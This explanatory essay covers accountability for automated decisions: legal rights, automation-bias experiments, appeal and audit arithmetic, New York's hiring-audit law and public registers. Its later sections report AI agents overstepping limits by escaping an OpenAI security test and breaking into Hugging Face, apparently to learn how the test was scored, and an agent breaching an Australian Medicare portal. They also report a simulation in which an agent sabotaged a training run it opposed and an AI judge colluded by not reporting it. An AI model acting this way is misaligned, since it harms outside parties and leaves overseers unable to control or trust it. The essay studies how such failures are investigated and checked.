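|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated, including scores that largely settle the result | An explanation and, where the company relies on a contract or consent, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force in the EU |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
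| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them | An explanation from the deployer | Formally applicable, but uncertain for credit and hiring until December 2027 |

If the plumber lives in Britain, she can therefore ask for a person to look at her case. British courts may take account of the two EU rulings but do not have to follow them.

### When an explanation moves the blame

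A clear explanation can also harm the person who receives it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations produced after a decision can draw attention away from the people who designed the system.

This can happen in two ways. People tend to blame an agent for the reasons behind its actions, so a system that appears to give reasons starts to look like something that can be at fault. In earlier experiments, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. An explanation can also make the affected person seem to have been in control. If the bank tells the plumber that £4,400 more would have got her the loan, a listener may conclude that she failed to earn enough. Designers choose which explanations people receive, so they can encourage either mistake.

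Lima and colleagues base this argument on studies of blame, trust and misleading explanations. They did not test whether adding an explanation to a real refusal shifts blame, so the size of the effect is unknown. But their argument shows a practical difference between two ways of using the same fact. If the bank tells the plumber to "earn £4,400 more", she has to act, whereas if it tells her "we took your income from January", she has a ground for appeal and the bank remains responsible for the error.

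They recommend using models simple enough for people to follow, rather than adding explanations to opaque ones later. They also want organisations to record who decided what at each stage, beginning with the choice to automate, and to test explanations on the people who will receive them. They doubt that companies will do this without binding regulation.

Blame can also fall on the employee closest to the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions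 that automation usually handled. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

A loan officer could end up in the same position if the bank makes her confirm every refusal but shows her only the score. If an ombudsman later finds that the plumber's income figure was wrong, the bank can say that a trained employee approved the decision, even though she could not have seen the error she was supposed to catch.

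### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that gave people some role in checking government algorithms. Green found little evidence that people could do the checking that the policies assigned to them, and warned that a promise of oversight could make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its planned oversight works.

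Later experiments have mostly supported the warning. In the one closest to the plumber's case, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their own biases also affected their decisions.

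In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar pattern in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the simulated AI favoured one race, people favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even when they thought it was poor.

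Experts can still be misled by an AI's errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with a language model's recommendations available. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

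In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI assistant, which they had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, compared with people who had no assistant, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate.

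Most of these experiments used invented cases, so nobody's job or loan was at stake. Researchers also planted far more errors than a good system would make, and people may sensibly stop checking advice that is nearly always right. Evidence from real decisions is more mixed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score before setting bail conditions. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. A person can therefore improve a system's decisions even when the two together do no better than the person alone.

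### The price of reviewing 200,000 refusals

Even a capable reviewer needs time to consider a disputed decision. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI makes each additional decision with very few extra resources, but a person must still look at the case to properly answer someone who disputes it. As an organisation automates more, the reviewer keeps the same formal responsibility but has less chance to exercise it. The article calls this growing gap an accountability lag.

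Its most striking example is PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Company doctors reportedly used it to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor was formally responsible for every denial. Patients received vaguely worded denial letters and had to appeal to have their claims examined more closely.

To see how the costs grow, suppose a lender's system refuses 200,000 applications a year and 5% of the refusals, or 10,000, are wrong. Applicants appeal 10% of both the correct and the wrong refusals, and a proper review takes 30 minutes.

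| What the lender reviews | Time per case | Staff hours a year | Wrong refusals that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 appeals | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Every refusal | 30 minutes | 100,000 | 0 |
| Every refusal, with the staff hired for appeals | 3 minutes | 10,000 | 0 |
| Every refusal, at Cigna's reported speed | 1.2 seconds | 67 | 0 |

If one employee can review cases for 1,600 hours a year, the first arrangement needs about six people and the second about 63. The last needs one person for less than two weeks. Under all but the first, the lender could say that a human had reviewed every refusal.

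Appeals leave most errors uncorrected, even if the reviewers are perfect, because most people who are wrongly refused don't appeal. If 10,000 people are wrongly refused and 1,000 of them appeal, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see will correct 600. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal, but even if 30% of those wrongly refused did, 7,000 people would not have their refusals reviewed.

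Stanford Law School suggests asking which safeguards would grow if a system were used a hundred times as much. Suppose the lender at first had 2,000 refusals, and one employee spent 30 minutes reviewing each, or 1,000 hours in total. If she had to review 200,000 in the same time, she would have 18 seconds for each.

The argument is weaker where many errors have the same cause. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals came from multiplying one month's income by twelve. About 400 of those people would appeal, and a reviewer who noticed the pattern could ask an engineer to correct the rule and rerun all the affected applications. That would take little more work than running them the first time. Automation makes this easier than correcting 4,000 separate human misjudgements, but only if someone is looking for patterns. In the Robodebt scheme, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging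 in individual cases, but the department kept using it.

### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

A reviewer can't explain even one refusal, let alone find a pattern, unless the organisation has kept a record of what happened. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version and instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a result.

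Suppliers also update models, so a system may behave differently by the time someone asks about a decision. If the bank refused the plumber in March and she asks for an explanation in September, the bank might run her application again and report what the new version does. It could sincerely give her a clear explanation that is wrong about why she was refused.

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU placed the duty on the agency that had calculated the score, whereas Article 86 places it on the deployer, which deals with the applicant but may have the least technical information. The plumber needs the bank to be her first point of contact because she has no contract with the software company. For that to work, the bank has to require its supplier to keep each version of its software and to reproduce past decisions on request. If the bank asks for this only after she complains, the supplier may already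 have deleted the evidence.

### When review has changed the result

Human review sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

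Those workers could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records, which they could look up. The Dutch caseworkers who received high-risk benefit applications could not see what had produced the score, and the loan officer who sees only "0.80" is in a similar position.

When reviewers see the AI's answer can also matter. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who were given the advice with an explanation. They also liked the arrangement less, which may be why companies seldom choose it.

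Reviewers can miss more mistakes when reporting one creates extra work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct any error they reported, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. If a bank makes its officers write a page to overturn a refusal but nothing to confirm one, it should expect them to confirm more refusals.

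Appeals also improve on routine checks because the affected person can bring evidence and point to the mistake. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, but the insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of those. This shows that a second review often changes the result, but people probably appeal their strongest cases, so it does not mean that 82% of all the denials were wrong. Many of the denials also had nothing to do with AI.

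The plumber's best chance is to obtain the page that lists her income as £18,000 and send it with her tax return to an officer who can overrule the system. The appeal would then take a few minutes, and she would get her van. To help the other seasonal earners, the officer would also need the power to make the bank search for every application in which the system had multiplied one month's income by twelve.

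## Do audits, public registers and outside investigations work?

To help the other seasonal earners, someone has to look for the January error in files that nobody has complained about. An auditor can do this without waiting for the plumber to appeal. So can a reporter who finds the scoring system in a public register, or an official who investigates after something has gone wrong. But all three need access to the bank's records and someone with the power to act on what they find.

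### What an audit examines

An audit compares what a system does with a standard. Kun describes a review of 435 auditing tools that divides the work into seven stages. Auditors have to discover that a system exists and how it might cause harm, and then choose the principles to judge it by. They gather information through access the company provides or by observing the system from outside. After analysing its performance, they explain the results to a wide audience and press for change. Kun treats these last steps as the equivalent of a sanction. They are a weak one, because an auditor can embarrass a company but usually can't order it to act.

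Testing from outside is older than AI. Researchers who study discrimination have long sent pairs of people who differ only in, say, ethnicity to the same landlord and compared how the landlord treats them. An auditor could test the plumber's bank without its cooperation by sending two applications from tradespeople who earn the same over a year, one after a quiet January and the other after a busy June. The test would show that the month affects the result, but not whether the fault lies in the form, the software or the bank's instructions.

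An auditor needs the files and the code. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data among the usual obstacles, along with disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness to use. Auditors also don't always have to publish their reports, and other auditors cannot learn from unpublished ones.

An audit can miss a problem by examining too little of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) studied Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of the people employers hired, a difference that could be chance. An auditor who compared only those two figures would have cleared the agency. The researchers followed applicants through each stage and found five disparities. The ratio of the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs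 and 0.76 for full-time ones, and salary gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

### How many files to check

An auditor can check a system for mistakes without reviewing every decision. If 1% of a bank's decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen files are all correct is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So if an auditor checks 299 random files and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

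At 30 minutes a file, auditing a sample of about 300 refusals takes about 150 hours, whether the bank has refused 20,000 people or 200,000. Reviewing all 200,000 refusals would take 100,000 hours.

But 299 files are only enough to discover that errors exist. The auditor needs about 1,500 to estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point. If two groups have error rates of 1% and 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 files from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

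A random sample can also miss errors that fall on a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants are self-employed, and the system misjudges 5% of them and nobody else. The sample of 299 would contain only about 15 self-employed people, and the auditor would have about a 47% chance of finding no mistakes. Drawing 59 files from the self-employed alone would cut that chance to below 5%. But the auditor has to suspect that the self-employed are worth checking, and the bank's records have to identify them.

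An audit also requires somebody to know the right answer for each file. An auditor can compare a recorded income with a tax return, but cannot tell from any file whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

### New York's audit law for hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

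The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

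For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets this test. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

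The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. An employer that posts no audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but posting a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

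Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and employers sometimes replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

Many of these audits lacked information about applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found that these gaps could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Suppose 40 more people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and 10 of them advance. An auditor who leaves them out still reports a ratio of 0.8. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 50 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.71.

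The law also leaves other choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. In Barcelona, that choice determined whether an auditor would have found anything.

### Auditing the enforcers

New York's law was supposed to expose biased software without anyone having to prove discrimination, but the city agency that enforces it waited for complaints. The State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls about hiring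 tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency.

A job applicant could hardly have discovered any of this. The Comptroller's office found it because it could examine the agency's work and had the staff to repeat it. But the office could only make recommendations, most of which the agency accepted, and the agency kept the power to fine employers.

The agency has since become more active overall. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took charge in 2026 with more staff, a larger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The city still needs that study three years after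 the audits began because the audits cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### Impact assessments and public registers

An audit examines a system that already exists, whereas an impact assessment is meant to expose problems before anyone uses the system. Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an impact assessment before launching a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions. The department answers a long questionnaire about the system, the people it affects and how easily someone could reverse its decisions. The answers produce a score and an impact level from 1 to 4. At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the result of the assessment.

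Departments have published few results. By 2024, a research team led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario had identified about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, while departments had published only 18 assessments. We can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because many of the 300 uses involved no decisions about people or began before the rule took effect. An outsider again cannot tell which of the uses without a published assessment should have had one.

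The questionnaire is also weak because the department that wants the system supplies the answers, so an official who thinks a mistake would be easy to reverse will give the system a lower score. Robodebt's designers might have described its debts as reversible because people could challenge them, even though a challenge could require six-year-old payslips.

Public registers are meant to show which systems a government uses. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it contained 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 37% said they were already using AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Not all of those uses had to be registered, but the 33 records covered only a small part of the government's use of AI.

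New York City keeps a register of the tools its agencies use. A spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the city's March report documented a record number of them. But the State Comptroller also reviewed this arrangement and found that the city relies on agencies to report their own systems. If an agency leaves one out, people outside the agency are unlikely to notice, because they don't know the system exists.

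Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that citizens cannot control a government's use of AI unless they know which systems exist, what they are for and where their data came from. But most people will never read a register, so journalists, researchers and campaign groups have to do it for them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore also wants a supervisor independent of the executive. In New York, the State Comptroller comes closer to that than the city office that compiles the city's inventory, because the Comptroller does not answer to the mayor.

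A register could have helped the Dutch parents, who did not know the tax office was scoring them. It would not help the plumber, because these registers cover governments and her lender is a private bank.

### The Hugging Face break-in, from disclosure to lawsuit

Investigations usually start after somebody notices a harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 went through nearly every stage of Kun's accountability cycle within five months, much faster than Robodebt did.

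OpenAI's agents escaped from the security test that OpenAI had delegated to them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's account that its security team noticed unusual activity by the models, while Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the intrusion.

Hugging Face first disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but said it did not know which model was behind it. About a week later, on July 21, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its records but could not identify the company responsible, so until OpenAI's announcement the public had a detailed account of the attack and nobody to question about it.

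OpenAI then let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days in total at its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26 and, according to Redwood Research, covers events from June 26 to July 13. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

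OpenAI had the right to redact the report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement offers some reassurance, but readers cannot check what the company removed. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and thought the law should require it if companies refused.

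The safety board can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone, and claimants cannot use its report in a suit for damages, so witnesses have less reason to conceal what happened. METR could not demand evidence or offer witnesses such protection, and it depended on OpenAI's consent.

Six days was also too short to establish why the models behaved as they did. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they would cover, including whether particular training runs had rewarded this kind of behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Investigators would need deep access, as well as training records that a company may not have kept.

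Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, uses the Ariane 5 inquiry to show what a fuller investigation can do. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Software that the rocket needed only on the ground had kept running and crashed, and so had its backup, which was doing the same calculation. The inquiry board looked beyond the faulty code and found that nobody had fully analysed or understood the decision to leave the software running. Programmers, testers and managers could each have caught the problem, but each had looked only at their own part of the project. No individual took the blame, but the findings changed how engineers thought about reliable software. Kroll argues more broadly that such an inquiry is possible only if organisations keep records of how they built and operated a system.

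OpenAI began making changes before any court had ruled, a shortcut that Kun's cycle allows. Its plan, set out in a technical report, includes stricter limits on network access from its research computers, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central team for handling incidents. The report also says that safeguards already used in OpenAI's products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the company knew how to detect such an attack but did not apply that protection effectively where it was testing its most dangerous capabilities.

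In September, another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. By November, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. Outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word that these substantial changes work, because the six-day investigation ended before the company made them.

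The cycle lacked only a forum that could impose consequences until November 16, when California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is asking a court to hold OpenAI legally responsible. A court can order the company to produce evidence, which METR could not do, and can impose a remedy without OpenAI's agreement. The court had not ruled by early December.

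### A breach that the government heard about months later

Another OpenAI incident shows how much depended on Hugging Face noticing the attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

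Hugging Face had published its account before OpenAI identified its models, so OpenAI had to respond to a public question. In the Australian case, the government did not know to ask for about three months. Even a government with strong powers to investigate cannot use them during such a delay, and evidence may disappear. A reporting deadline would help. The GDPR, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach. But a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a breach gives it little reason to look for one, so the law would also have to require monitoring.

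### Separating the agent from its reviewer

Audits and investigations take weeks, while the agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions in a few days. DeBardeleben therefore wants some checks to happen before an AI agent acts. The central rule is that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. Organisations already apply this rule to people, for example by requiring one employee to request a payment and another to approve it.

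At the plumber's bank, one model might draft a refusal. A second would check the draft for mistakes against the evidence, including her tax return. A gate would hold sensitive or uncertain cases until a person or an independent system approved them. The program that sent the letter could not change the records, and another process would monitor it as it ran. Later, an auditor would read months of decisions together. That could reveal a gradual change, such as an agent skipping slightly more income checks each week, even if no single decision looked alarming.

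The benefit depends on how different the reviewer is from the first model. Suppose the first model makes 1,000 mistakes, and the reviewer catches 90% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 100 get through. If the reviewer comes from the same developer and misreads January incomes in the same way, it might be unable to recognise 800 of the mistakes. It would then catch 180 of the other 200, and 820 would get through, even though the bank could truthfully say that a second system had reviewed every decision.

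DeBardeleben cites a simulation run by Anthropic in which this kind of failure occurred. An AI research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the agent because it shared the agent's objection. DeBardeleben recommends giving reviewers different information and a different goal, and using models from different developers. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses, since they are trained on similar text by similar methods. An attacker might also mislead several of them at once through a tool they all use. DeBardeleben accepts this and claims only that separation makes a mistake less likely to go unnoticed.

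The rule applies to organisations as well as software. A New York employer decides whether it needs an audit, chooses and pays the auditor, and posts the result. OpenAI designed the test that went wrong, ran the containment that failed and set the terms on which outsiders could investigate. Both cases had a separate reviewer, but the organisation under review controlled much of what the reviewer could do.

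### Pasquale's objection

A company with millions of decisions to check will want AI to do much of the auditing, and OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment around its training. But the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues in Real Life's *Odd Numbers* that algorithms alone cannot meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable.

The objection is that an automated audit tests only what someone has chosen to measure. Researchers found that commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes with Black faces, and one response was to improve the systems' accuracy on those faces. An automated audit could measure that improvement exactly. It could not determine whether the police should be able to match every face to a name, and Black communities that already face heavy surveillance might reasonably prefer that the system not recognise them at all. Pasquale thinks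 that engineers and companies tend to treat a demand for accountability as a problem that more data or a better formula can solve. If a system is accountable to the wider public, people must also be able to argue that nobody should build or use it.

Pasquale was writing about scoring and surveillance, not about AI agents that review each other, and concedes that more algorithmic methods can sometimes make accountability fairer. The argument therefore doesn't count against using a second model to catch misread incomes. Kroll's two senses of correctness show the limits of that check. A program can check whether a system follows its designers' rules, but people have to debate whether those rules are right, and the people the system affects need some way to take part. An AI auditor could confirm that the bank deducts exactly 40 points from every self-employed applicant, as its policy requires,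 and report no errors even if that policy is unfair.

### What each mechanism can see and impose

| Mechanism | Who can start it | What it can see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test applications | Almost anyone able to apply | The system's answers | Bad publicity |
| New York hiring audit | The employer, which decides whether the law applies | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Nothing for a bad result; the city can fine an employer that skips the audit |
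| Canadian impact assessment | The department that wants the system | The department's own answers | Stricter safeguards at higher impact levels |
| British register | The department that uses the system | What the department records | Nothing directly |
| State Comptroller's review | The Comptroller | The enforcement agency's work | Recommendations |
| METR's investigation | METR, with OpenAI's consent | What OpenAI showed it in six days | Published findings |
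| California's lawsuit | The state | Evidence that the court orders OpenAI to produce | Whatever remedy the court grants |
| Separate reviewer | The deployer | Proposed actions and their records | A block on an action before it happens |

The organisation being examined decides whether half of these checks happen. The others don't need its consent, but they either reveal little, as paired tests do, or come late, as lawsuits do. A bank regulator with the power to demand randomly chosen files would avoid both problems.

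Such a regulator could find the plumber's error by checking a small sample of refusals. In the earlier example, the January rule caused 4,000 of the lender's 200,000 refusals, or 2%. A random sample of 299 refusals would contain about six of these, and the chance of it containing none would be roughly one in 400. A New York audit would not help, because it compares races and sexes and has no category for people with seasonal incomes. The regulator's staff would have to compare the income on each file with a tax return, because all 299 files would pass if they only checked that the software had correctly multiplied January's figure by twelve.
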